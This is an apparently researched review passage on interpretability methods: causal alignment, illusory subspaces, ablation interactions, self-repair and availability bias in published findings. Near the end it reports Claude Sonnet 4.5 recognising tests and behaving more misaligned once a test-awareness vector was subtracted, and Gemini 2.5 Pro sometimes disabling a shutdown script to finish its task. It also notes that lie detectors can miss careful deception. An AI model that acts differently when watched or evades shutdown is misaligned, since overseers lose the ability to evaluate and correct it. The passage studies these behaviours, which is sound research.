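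They could. On hierarchical equality, rotations again failed in the third layer, but a flexible non-linear map matched the algorithm almost perfectly in all three layers. The next test used Pythia, a family of language models, on a task called indirect object identification. A text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and the model has to complete a sentence like "Kristi gave it to" with the other name. The hypothesized algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. Non-linear maps reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models with random weights, even though these models don't meet the theorem's last condition.

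The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task around training step 3,000. A complex non-linear map fitted the model almost perfectly throughout training, even before it began to learn the task. The accuracy of a linear map rose roughly as the model's performance improved.

A researcher who allows only linear maps may conclude that a variable is absent when the network stores it nonlinearly, but one who allows any map can confirm an algorithm that the network doesn't run. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose a limit between these extremes. Researchers faced the same problem with complex probes and never fully resolved it.

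How much we miss by using only linear maps depends on how often networks store variables non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had found a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model, although there are examples in small networks. This is only weak evidence that such variables are rare in large models, because most searches have used linear maps, which would have missed them.

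Researchers can also check whether a map is doing the computation itself instead of finding it in the network. One way is to test the map on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues' map failed on names that weren't in its training data, so it had not captured a general rule about the order of names. Another way is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained network and see whether it scores equally well. When Geiger and colleagues did this with rotations, the score stayed at chance in small random networks but rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, so even linear maps such as rotations need this check.

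Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks use the same algorithm without specifying what that algorithm is. For each network, they create variants by altering components that don't affect its behavior on the task. They then check whether the activations of one network's variants resemble the other network's activations as much as they resemble each other. On indirect object identification, agreement between GPT-2 and Pythia models averaged 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This fits earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. The method still relies on linear comparisons of activations, so it doesn't fully avoid the linearity assumption.

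### Can a learned direction create its own effect?

Keeping the map linear doesn't remove every problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a swap along a learned direction can change the output as predicted even though the network doesn't normally use that direction. Their simplest example is a network that outputs its own input. It turns an input x into three activations, (x, 0, x), and then computes

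output = 0 × (first) + 2 × (second) + 1 × (third)

The signal travels through the third neuron. The first neuron varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output, but it is always 0.

If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, swapping only along the direction that combines the first two neurons equally changes the base run's activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had swapped the third neuron. But no ordinary input gives the second neuron a value of 2. The first neuron's difference between the two inputs activates a pathway that is otherwise dormant.

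Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. They used distributed alignment search to look for the order of the names in a block of layer 8 neurons that earlier research had found to contribute little to this task, and in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. The scores are the percentage by which a swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, so a score above 100 means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

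| What the researchers copied | Neuron block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction, minus the part that later weights ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |

If part of the direction has no effect on anything downstream, removing that part should make little difference. Removing it made little difference in the residual stream but eliminated most of the effect in the neuron block. Makelov and colleagues concluded that the residual stream direction was real and the neuron block direction was largely an illusion.

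Wu, Geiger and colleagues disputed this in a 2024 reply, arguing that good explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. In the toy network, for example, rotating the three activations gives an equally valid description in which the "illusory" direction carries the signal and the other two are the disconnected and dormant ones. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that it doesn't work in a real model, where such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

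Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare every learned swap with a swap of the whole state at the same place. Copying the whole state involves no learning, so its effect comes from the network alone. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts of the state add up to the effect of swapping the whole. In the toy network, the sum is exact. The illusory direction and the third neuron each raise the output by 4, and the one remaining direction lowers it by 4. The total is an increase of 4, the same as from swapping the whole state.

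A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest shifts the output in the opposite direction. In GPT-2's neuron block, that opposing shift would have to be roughly 55 percentage points. A larger effect doesn't mean that the learned direction isolates the concept more cleanly, though researchers have often read large effects that way. The part also exceeds the whole in the residual stream (140.7 against 123.6 percent), where Makelov and colleagues considered the direction genuine.

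Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess to the usual training objective, which keeps rewarding a larger change in the output even after the swap has changed it as much as replacing the entire input would. For movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction learned this way moved the model's answer three times as far as replacing the whole review did. When they instead trained the search to reproduce the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess went away. This held across fourteen models for swaps just before the output. Inside the network, training with the usual objective also produced effects at places where copying the whole state had no significant effect.

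As a simple safeguard, researchers can report the effect of the whole-state swap next to that of the learned one, though this doesn't settle whether a pathway that normally cancels out belongs to the model's computation. Interchange intervention accuracy can hide the problem because it records only which answer wins, not by how much. The problem doesn't affect the experiment on who loves what, since Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied whole states.

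### Parts that drive the answer and parts that represent the relation

Searching for the parts of a model with the largest causal effect can also miss parts that represent a relation more generally. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied seven relations, including "is the opposite of" and "causes", in four Llama and Qwen models. They presented each relation through examples in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple choice.

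They ranked the models' attention heads in two ways. To measure a head's causal effect, they took a prompt with no consistent relation, such as "house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?", copied in the head's average output from prompts that paired words with their opposites, and measured how much more likely the model became to answer "dirty". The second ranking measured consistency. A head scored well if its outputs were similar for prompts with the same relation, whatever their format.

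The two rankings shared few of their top heads. No head in any of the four models ranked in the top five of both lists, and the top 20 shared between zero and four heads. The top 100 shared between 6 and 39, which in some models was more than chance would produce.

A function vector is the sum of the outputs of the heads with the largest causal effect, and a concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the most consistent heads. Opiełka and colleagues used both for steering. In one example, Llama 3.1 70B was about to translate "salty" into French, and they steered it toward giving the word's opposite instead. The table shows how much the probability of "sweet" rose, in percentage points, depending on the format of the prompts used to compute each vector.

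| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | 56 | 49 |
| French, open-ended | Not among the top five increases | 54 |
| English, multiple choice | Not among the top five increases | 35 |

The function vector from French prompts promoted French words, and the one from multiple-choice prompts mainly promoted an opening bracket. These vectors had captured the prompt format along with the relation. Across all the relations, function vectors had stronger effects when the formats matched, and concept vectors were more consistent when the formats differed.

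The concept vectors are evidence that the model has a general representation of opposites, not only separate ones for each format. As with other steering results, though, their effect doesn't show that the model normally relies on them. A researcher who used only the causal ranking might conclude that the general representation doesn't exist. Copying activations between prompts of different formats again identified the heads behind the function vectors but not those behind the concept vectors. But the researchers tested one head at a time, which can miss heads that work together.

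## Concepts carried by many parts at once

Ablating one part of a network may not change the output even though the model uses the concept that part carries, as with the two components that could each trigger a refusal. Suppose the workplace classifier contains two neurons that respond to a professional-looking scene, neuron a to the clothes and neuron b to the furniture. Each is either on (1) or off (0), and both are on for a photograph of an office. Let Y(a, b) be 1 if the classifier outputs "workplace" and 0 otherwise.

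If the classifier needs only one of the neurons ("a or b"), ablating either alone leaves the answer unchanged, but ablating both reverses it. If it needs both ("a and b"), ablating either alone reverses the answer. Each neuron then seems responsible for the whole effect, so the separate effects add up to twice the effect of ablating both.

| | "a or b" | "a and b" |
|---|---|---|
| Y(1, 1), both on | 1 | 1 |
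| Y(0, 1), a ablated | 1 | 0 |
| Y(1, 0), b ablated | 1 | 0 |
| Y(0, 0), both ablated | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of the separate effects | 0 | 2 |
| Effect of ablating both | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 |

The interaction has the same formula as for image edits with side effects:

Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0)

The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for "or" and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for "and". It would be 0 if each neuron added a fixed amount to a score. The interaction always equals the sum of the separate effects minus the joint effect. Adding up the effects of single ablations therefore understates the joint effect when the interaction is negative and overstates it when it is positive.

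In the "or" case, which philosophers call overdetermination, an effect has several causes, each sufficient by itself. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that redundant causes are very common in neural networks and that methods that change one part at a time systematically miss them. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) found "and", "or" and additive connections in a circuit for indirect object identification. The "and" connections mostly combined parts with different functions, while the "or" connections usually joined parts in nearby layers.

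### Measuring interactions in language models

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured the interaction between one component of a language model and everything else in it. In their main example, GPT-2 Small performed indirect object identification, the task of naming the person who receives something. They recorded the margin, the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the wrong one. Each original text repeats the giver's name and was paired with a text that uses different names and repeats none of them, so the paired text gives no clue about the right answer.

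In the usual test, an interchange intervention, researchers copy one component's activation from the partner into the original run and record how far the margin falls. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also copied in the opposite direction and recorded how far the margin rose in the partner run. The fall minus the rise is the interaction. These are the results for three attention heads:

| Head | Fall in the original run | Rise in the partner run | Interaction |
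|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover (copies the correct name to the output) | 0.29 | 2.58 | −2.28 |
| Backup name mover | 0.11 | 0.48 | −0.37 |
| Duplicate detector (notices that a name has occurred before) | 0.54 | 0.00 | +0.54 |

The name mover raises the margin by 2.58 when nothing else in the model favors the correct name, but replacing its activation in the original run lowers the margin by only 0.29. This resembles "or", while the duplicate detector resembles "and" because its signal that a name is repeated has no effect unless other heads act on it.

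If there were no interactions, both measures would rank the heads in the same order. In GPT-2 Small, the rankings had a correlation of 0.996 for subject-verb agreement and 0.51 for the names task. The correlation for the names task was only 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium. For a task about which years come later, it was 0.10 in GPT-2 XL.

The agreement texts differed from their partners in only one word, which helps explain the high correlation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that an interaction can't exceed the product of how much the component's output changes between the two texts, how much the rest of the model changes, and how sharply the later computation curves. Counterfactual pairs that differ very little therefore keep interactions small, but they can also hide part of the computation. When the researchers only swapped the names, both texts still contained a repeated name, and the usual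 ranking left out four heads that help process the repetition.

Interactions were also rare in small transformers compiled from programs. Researchers use these models to test circuit-finding methods because the correct circuit is known from the program. In 99 of 129 programs, the interaction was practically zero for every component and every pair of inputs. A method can therefore do well on these models and still fail on trained ones.

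Interactions explain two known failures in GPT-2 Small. First, the usual test misses backup heads. Four of them ranked between 4th and 12th out of 144 by the rise in the partner run, but between 15th and 128th by the fall in the original run. Second, ablating all 144 heads lowered the margin by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from ablating only the 26 heads in the circuit. The heads outside the circuit add 1.44 to the margin when the circuit is intact, but subtract 1.08 when it is ablated.

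Using the rise instead of the fall doesn't solve the problem, because eight of the nine heads that detect repetition or support that step rank outside the top 26 or, at best, score barely above zero. A negative interaction also doesn't show which other part is redundant. Three of the four backup heads mattered about as much with the name movers ablated as with them intact.

### Self-repair

In the hydra effect, also called self-repair, later parts of a model partly make up for an ablated one. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated single layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model while it recalled facts. When they ablated a middle layer, changes in later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost score. The effect appeared even though the model had been trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Earlier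 researchers had suspected that dropout was the cause.

Rushing and Nanda (*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, 2024) found the same behavior after ablating individual heads on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one word to the next. They attributed perhaps 30 percent of it to normalization, which rescales a model's activations to a standard size. Ablating a head often makes the activations smaller overall, so normalization enlarges what remains.

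Rushing and Nanda traced another part of self-repair to neurons that cancel some of what earlier components write. In their example, an early component adds x to a word's score and a later one subtracts 0.7x, for a net gain of 0.3x. Ablating the early component also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x. It looks as if the model has restored 0.7x, although the later component is still following the same rule. They doubted that self-repair as a whole had a single explanation.

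Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does, and that the explanation is this kind of standing opposition. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57 percent of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these core neurons from its normal value (λ = 1) through a neutral midpoint (λ = 0) to its value for the opposite statement (λ = −1). They then measured how much each later component contributed to the verdict, and fitted

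contribution = own + γλ

where "own" and γ are constants for that component, with a separate "own" for true and false statements. A backup that switched on only after the signal disappeared would contribute nothing new at first and then rise. Instead, the contributions changed roughly in a straight line. Of 81 later components, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights, which oppose the core neurons (γ below zero).

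This is good evidence against an emergency switch in these cases, but it comes from one task with a one-word answer. Ahmad and colleagues also chose the 81 components because their weights favored or suppressed words about truth, so the share of counterweights may differ elsewhere. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the names task followed the same rule.

Self-repair may also weaken in larger models. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated heads that retrieve the correct name in six Pythia models, then compared the contribution they had removed with how much the margin fell. In the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, removing a contribution of 0.5 slightly raised the margin. In the largest, with 12 billion, the margin fell by about 0.38.

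Much of the difference came from heads that normally reduce the correct name's margin. They subtracted 1.1 from it in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so the largest model had less of this suppression to lose. Other heads still helped offset the ablation. When Gupta and colleagues ablated slightly more and prevented selected backup heads from changing their output, the loss in the largest model grew from 0.58 to 0.88.

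How much a model compensates for an ablation depends on more than the model's size. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model made up for about a third of the removed contribution, while McGrath and colleagues found 70 percent in a model of similar size. They ablated whole layers during factual recall, so the task and the size of the ablated part probably matter too.

### What a null result supports

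If ablating a part doesn't change the output, a researcher can conclude that the output didn't need that part on the tested prompts, given the replacement value used and that the rest of the network could adjust to the ablation. The part may still carry the concept, and the output may still depend on the concept.

The replacement value matters because setting an activation to zero doesn't necessarily remove its information. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 for a true statement and 3 for its false counterpart, so the neutral value is 4. Zero is far below 3, so it may act on the rest of the model as a strong signal that the statement is false. Ahmad and colleagues show that zeroing a neuron, or setting it to its average, can therefore be a different intervention for every pair of statements.

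Testing more prompts doesn't necessarily help. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in the intact model. The two can have the same activation, the same local influence on the output and no effect when ablated. Only removing the part that the backup would replace reveals the difference.

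Editing the input avoids some of this difficulty because it changes what every neuron receives. If a clean edit that makes an office look less professional lowers the score, but ablating a suspected neuron doesn't, the concept matters and the classifier doesn't depend on that neuron alone. But inputs can also be redundant. Replacing only the suits may not lower the score if the furniture is enough to keep it high. Similarly, SAIA rarely found both attributes when a model relied on either one.

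A null result is more informative if the researcher also holds later parts at their normal outputs, which prevents them from compensating. If the model's output still doesn't change, the ablated part has no direct effect on it under that ablation. The part could still influence the output through the parts held fixed, so the ordinary ablation is still necessary.

### Ablating several parts together

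Joint ablation can reveal redundancy that single ablations miss. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 Small on the task about years. Ablating one early block of neurons lowered the model's margin by 0.374, and ablating the next block lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate effects.

The difficulty is choosing which parts to ablate together. With n parts there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ possible combinations, including the one in which nothing is ablated.

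| Parts | Pairs | Groups of three | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 neurons | 15 | 20 | 64 |
| 26 heads (the names circuit) | 325 | 2,600 | 67 million |
| 144 heads (all of GPT-2 Small) | 10,296 | 487,344 | 2 × 10⁴³ |
| 458,752 neurons (Llama-3.1-8B) | 105 billion | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | a number with 138,099 digits |

Testing only pairs takes less computation, but it can miss three parts that compensate for one another, because no pair shows an effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore conclude that correcting exactly for interactions is intractable in large models. They recommend measuring interactions, rather than trying to eliminate them, as a warning that a component's importance depends on other components.

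A researcher who already knows one important group of heads can search for others with fewer runs. Gong and colleagues started with the three name movers in GPT-2 Small. Ablating all three reduced the margin of 2.57 by only 0.28. They then ablated each of the other 141 heads, once with the name movers intact and once with them ablated, and ranked the heads by how much their effect grew in the second case. This takes 284 runs per prompt, including two shared reference runs, and the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of heads.

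After the name movers were ablated, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that left the name movers intact. When the researchers instead ablated three other heads, which damaged the model by a similar amount, the figure fell to 40 percent. So the growth depended on which heads were missing, not only on how badly the model was damaged.

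The method needs a starting point, which is a serious limitation when every part is redundant and ablating one part at a time reveals nothing. Its results were also less clear elsewhere. The correlation between a head's growth and the repair it carried out was positive in eleven of the twelve tests, which covered four mechanisms, but it averaged 0.12.

Larger ablations also do more general damage, so researchers need to ablate random groups of the same size for comparison and check the effect on unrelated text, as Gong and colleagues did.

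### Behaviors that depend on few parts

Some behaviors depend on so few parts that these difficulties are manageable. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components tend to matter far more than the rest, so partial self-repair usually won't hide them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's choice of verb in subject-verb agreement. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) found that 18 neurons and one attention head captured most of the same behavior in a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. That model learned agreement within the first 2 percent of training, using a larger group of neurons that later shrank.

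In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for small groups of neurons without choosing the behaviors in advance. They recorded which neurons in Llama-3.1-8B tended to matter together across ten million prompts, then tested the groups on new prompts. One group of six neurons makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Ablating this group changed the model's next word after "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial".

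On prompts ending in "an", ablating all six neurons changed the probability of the model's preferred word by 0.42 on average. Keeping these six, plus four neurons that are active on most kinds of text, and ablating the other 86,006 in the same layers changed it by only 0.08. But ablating any one of the six did almost nothing. Ablating neurons one at a time can therefore fail to identify the few that a behavior depends on. Once a researcher has found the group, testing all 64 combinations of ablated and intact neurons is easy.

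Most of this evidence concerns grammar or other choices that show up in the next word. The true-or-false verdict is more abstract, but it is also a single word. Shilov and colleagues could explain at least one layer's contribution with a small group of neurons on 10.3 percent of new prompts. They could do this for twelve or more layers on 3.3 percent. The remaining prompts may involve computations spread over many neurons, or small groups that the search didn't find.

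## Whether ease of editing distorts what interpretability concludes

A search for small groups of neurons can only find behaviors that depend on small groups. Tests that require clean edits may have a similar limitation. If researchers can easily edit color but not formality, they will confirm more cases of reliance on color, even if models rely on both equally often. Availability bias here means that confirmed findings tend to over-represent concepts that are easy to edit.

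### A model of the filter

Before a true reliance becomes a confirmed finding, someone has to propose it, edit the concept cleanly, and observe an effect large enough to pass the test. For each kind of concept,

share of confirmed findings ∝ true share × P(proposed) × P(clean edit) × P(passes)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Each probability applies only to the reliances that got through the previous step.

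In an invented example, there are 100 cases across a collection of image classifiers where a classifier actually relies on a concept. The concept is local in 60 of these cases and relational or diffuse in the other 40.

| | Local | Relational or diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| True reliances | 60 | 40 |
| Chance that someone proposes it | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Chance of a clean edit | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Chance that the effect passes the test | 0.8 | 0.6 |
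| Expected confirmed findings | 34.6 | 4.8 |

Relational and diffuse concepts make up 40 percent of the true reliances but only 12 percent of the confirmed ones.

Difficulty of editing causes only part of this drop. If a perfect image editor raised the second group's chance of a clean edit to 0.9, researchers would confirm about 11 of its reliances instead of 5, and its share would rise to 24 percent. That is well below 40 percent because researchers would still propose these concepts less often and find smaller effects.

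Researchers may never propose a concept if they expect editing it to fail. V-SEAM's filters, for example, removed most of the difficult questions before any editing began. The published record then contains few failed edits, so editing looks easier than it is.

The last step also depends on how researchers measure success, because ranking by effect size favors the inflated effects that Tanyel and Ayvaz described.

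Interpretability research leaves out some concepts because nobody has a word for them. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) discusses research suggesting that neural networks learn non-human concepts as well as human ones. It is unclear whether people could understand the non-human ones, even in principle.

### When true findings mislead

All 39 confirmed findings in the example are true. If a classifier relies on the color of a chair, that remains true no matter how many of its other dependencies researchers have missed. Availability bias is therefore different from a high rate of false findings. It becomes a problem when someone draws a conclusion from what the list of findings leaves out.

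Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the workplace classifier relies on the scene looking professional, and initially considers this 50 percent likely. Nobody has confirmed such a reliance. But in the example, 88 percent of true relational or diffuse reliances remain unconfirmed. If the tests never confirm a false reliance, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

(0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.47

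The absence of a finding here is almost no evidence against reliance. For a local concept with the same starting probability, the probability of reliance after no finding would be 0.30, because only 42 percent of true local reliances remain unconfirmed. An engineer who gave both absences the same weight might fix the reliance on chair color and then deploy the classifier in a country where people dress casually for work, and it could fail there.

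Someone could also draw the wrong conclusion about models in general. In the example, 88 percent of confirmed findings concern local concepts, but that doesn't mean 88 percent of what these classifiers rely on is local.

False findings can instead inflate the number of findings about relational and diffuse concepts, because the side effects of an unclean edit can change the output of a classifier that doesn't use the concept. Suppose researchers also propose 20 such concepts that the classifiers don't use. With a 0.4 chance of a clean edit for each, they would have only unclean edits for 12 of them. If they ran those tests anyway and the output changed in half of them, they would add 6 false findings to the 4.8 true ones. Accepting unclean edits would therefore make findings about these concepts unreliable, although requiring clean edits makes them too rare.

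### What researchers choose to test

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) warns of "streetlight interpretability", in which researchers choose tasks because they are simple to study. The name comes from the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) compared ways of making language models write about a chosen topic. Their ten main topics were beauty, chess, coffee, dogs, football, New York, pink, San Francisco, snow and yoga. They explained that they chose these partly because checking whether a word appears is much easier than measuring an abstract concept such as sycophancy. The topics also had labeled features in existing sparse autoencoders, appeared in the models' vocabularies, and made it easy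 to collect example sentences.

This choice was reasonable given their aim of testing the methods in the easiest setting, but it also affected which method performed best. The logit lens and a variant of it usually succeeded most often. The logit lens describes activations in terms of the model's vocabulary, so a list of common words suits it well. Bhalla and colleagues also tried three more complex concepts: religious speech, gendered language and writing in French. No method that intervened on activations worked consistently across these concepts and models, and the logit lens could not be used for French. A list of easy concepts can therefore mislead researchers about their methods as well as about models.

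Even the complex concepts had to be easy to find and score. The researchers chose them from features already in the sparse autoencoders and detected religious and gendered language by looking for keywords.

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether image generators had really lost the concepts that researchers tried to remove, using ten objects and three art styles. An art style affects the whole picture, so the list includes diffuse concepts, but it includes no relations. Existing classifiers could recognize both the objects and the styles, so the list may reflect what was easy to score more than what was easy to edit.

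These two lists don't represent the whole field. Several lists from 2025 and 2026 are broader, including the one Fan and colleagues used for steering, which ranges from emojis to personas. Opiełka and colleagues studied only relations. Steering works well for many abstract concepts, so a field that relied mainly on it might even over-represent them.

Circuit research also studies many relations. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) lists tasks for evaluating interpretability research, drawn largely from earlier circuit studies. They include deciding whether one year is later than another, checking whether brackets balance, and finding the largest value in a list. A simple rule determines the correct answer to these tasks for every input, but no such rule determines whether one person is being condescending to another. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*,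 add that many studies of language models examine only the next token, although people use these models to write long texts. For circuits, the relevant difference may therefore be between concepts with and without an agreed answer, rather than between local and relational concepts.

### Agents may repeat earlier choices

AI agents could reduce the bias by testing far more hypotheses than people have time for. They could also reinforce it if researchers judge the agents by how well they reproduce published findings.

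In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent that explains what each component of a known circuit does. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.1, proposed three to five hypotheses at a time and made about 14 tool calls per component, including experiments. The researchers compared its explanations with those of human experts on six circuits from earlier research. The agent did fairly well, but no better than the same language model when it was given a fixed set of results and couldn't run experiments.

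Comparing a model's explanation of a circuit with the published one can reward recall or guessing. Without running any experiments, Claude could list the components of the GPT-2 circuit for indirect object identification, including the position of each attention head. For another task, it guessed an algorithm similar to the published one. Haklay and colleagues note that the literature covers only a small set of behaviors, which makes guessing easier. But memory doesn't explain everything, because the explanations for the indirect object identification circuit became much less accurate when they replaced more than 70 percent of each experimental result with shuffled values.

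The published answers may also be incomplete. Earlier researchers had described one head in a Pythia model as attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42 percent of cases. An agent that reported this would lose points for disagreeing with the published answer.

One proposed score needs no expert answers. If an agent claims that two attention heads have the same function, researchers can swap the heads' weights and check whether the model's predictions stay roughly the same. This score doesn't reward an agent for repeating the literature, but it only measures whether the agent grouped the heads sensibly, not whether it described them correctly.

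The bias could compound if agents learn from the literature which concepts to propose. Suppose 12 percent of an agent's true hypotheses are relational or diffuse, the same share as in the 39 confirmed findings. After editing and testing, such hypotheses would make up only about 4 percent of the agent's confirmed findings. Training the next agent on those findings would reduce the share further.

### What the survey of 186 claims measured

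In a pilot survey, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. They assigned one of Pearl's levels to the method behind each claim and one to its wording. For example, an ablation study provides evidence at the level of intervention. Describing the result as "the circuit" for a behavior implies that no other circuit would suffice, which the survey places at the counterfactual level.

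Of the 185 scorable claims, 99 (53.5 percent) could be read as stronger than their evidence. The gap was one level for 76 claims and two levels for 23. A typical two-level gap occurs when researchers train a probe and write that the model "encodes" a concept. The rate was nearly the same in abstracts as elsewhere in the papers, so lack of space doesn't explain it.

The exact figure depends on how one interprets ordinary scientific language. Excluding 12 claims whose gap came only from a conventional verb or the word "the" lowers it to 47 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 originally labeled the claims with human oversight, and when it relabeled them with a single fixed prompt, the figure was 41.9 percent. Seven language models all agreed on the level of the wording for only about a third of the claims. The survey also treated "may encode" the same as "encodes", because it was meant to measure how a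 reader could misunderstand a claim, not what its authors believed.

None of this measures availability bias. Joshi and colleagues did not test whether the findings were correct, and one of their examples of strong wording came from a paper whose results several groups had replicated. They also didn't record whether each claim was about a local, relational or diffuse concept, and they had no way to count the hypotheses that researchers had abandoned. Labeling the 186 claims by type of concept would take little work. It would show the mix of concepts in published claims, but not how that mix differs from what models rely on.

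No published study appears to measure this difference directly. The concept lists show that some researchers have deliberately chosen easy concepts, which makes the bias plausible, but they don't show how large the bias is or whether it has led the field to a wrong conclusion.

### Perhaps models do rely on simple cues

One could argue that most findings are about local concepts because models mostly rely on them. Training reinforces any cue that helps predict the label, and the color of an object may be easier to learn than the arrangement of several objects.

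This could be true, but the published findings can't establish it. If relational and diffuse concepts make up 12 percent of confirmed findings, their true share could be 40 percent with the filter from the example, or 12 percent with no filter. Researchers can separate these two explanations only by estimating the chances at each step. The filter would distort the findings even if the true share were low. With a true share of 12 percent, the same filter would leave only about 3 percent of confirmed findings about these concepts.

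### Explanations found in random networks

Another reply is that causal tests may be selective, but purely correlational methods are worse because they find explanations where there is nothing to explain. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond, because it tested many spots without correcting for those that would appear to respond by chance.

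Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, describe similar errors in research on neural networks. They gave 300 sentences from film reviews to an untrained version of BERT with random weights. Several of the main patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. This can happen because a random network's activations still depend on the words in the input, and a probe can learn which words tend to appear in positive reviews.

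They recommend applying the same method to the trained network and to copies with random weights. If a probe scores higher on the trained network than on all of 99 random copies, another random network would have a 1 in 100 chance of doing the same. In their tests, this comparison eliminated some false discoveries and substantially shrank the remaining effects. They consider it a very low bar, since an explanation can pass and still be wrong.

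Méloux and colleagues list causal methods among those that can produce explanations for random networks, and Sutter and colleagues' flexible alignment maps are an example. The dead salmon problem therefore doesn't show that correlational methods err more often than causal ones. A fair comparison would apply both kinds of method to the same models, for which we already know what they rely on, and count the errors.

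Even if causal methods did better in that comparison, they could still have availability bias, because a method can produce few false findings and still miss most of the true ones. Probes can help reveal this bias because they don't require editing. A researcher can train a probe for formality, for example, as long as people can label which texts are formal. However, Sharkey and colleagues point out that probes only find concepts that someone has defined in advance. If probes detected many relational concepts that nobody had managed to test by intervention, researchers would at least know which concepts causal methods might be missing.

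### Usefulness as the standard

Some researchers think the field should worry less about whether its list of findings is complete. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend judging research by a proxy task, a measurable task that stands in for a larger goal. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researchers that they had made progress toward that goal.

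Their main example involves a diffuse concept, a model's awareness that it is being tested. Anthropic's existing tests found no misaligned behavior in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become good at recognizing tests. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8 percent. They could learn that the original result was misleading without a complete account of how the model recognizes tests, or proof that the vector changed nothing else.

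In a second example, Nanda and colleagues changed only the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems, which could have looked like a desire to keep running. They read the model's written reasoning and suspected it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated that shutdown came first, the model always complied. A researcher who insisted on a clean edit of "wanting to survive" might never have run a test.

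Orgad and colleagues take a similar position but define usefulness more broadly, to include improving performance and helping people such as doctors decide when to trust a model. They want researchers to compare their methods with simple alternatives such as prompting. They also accept that exploratory work has value before anyone knows how to use it.

Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. Nanda and colleagues recognize this danger and give the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model openly writes that it should lie. Such a detector could score perfectly on a benchmark of explicit lies but miss a model that deceives people more carefully.

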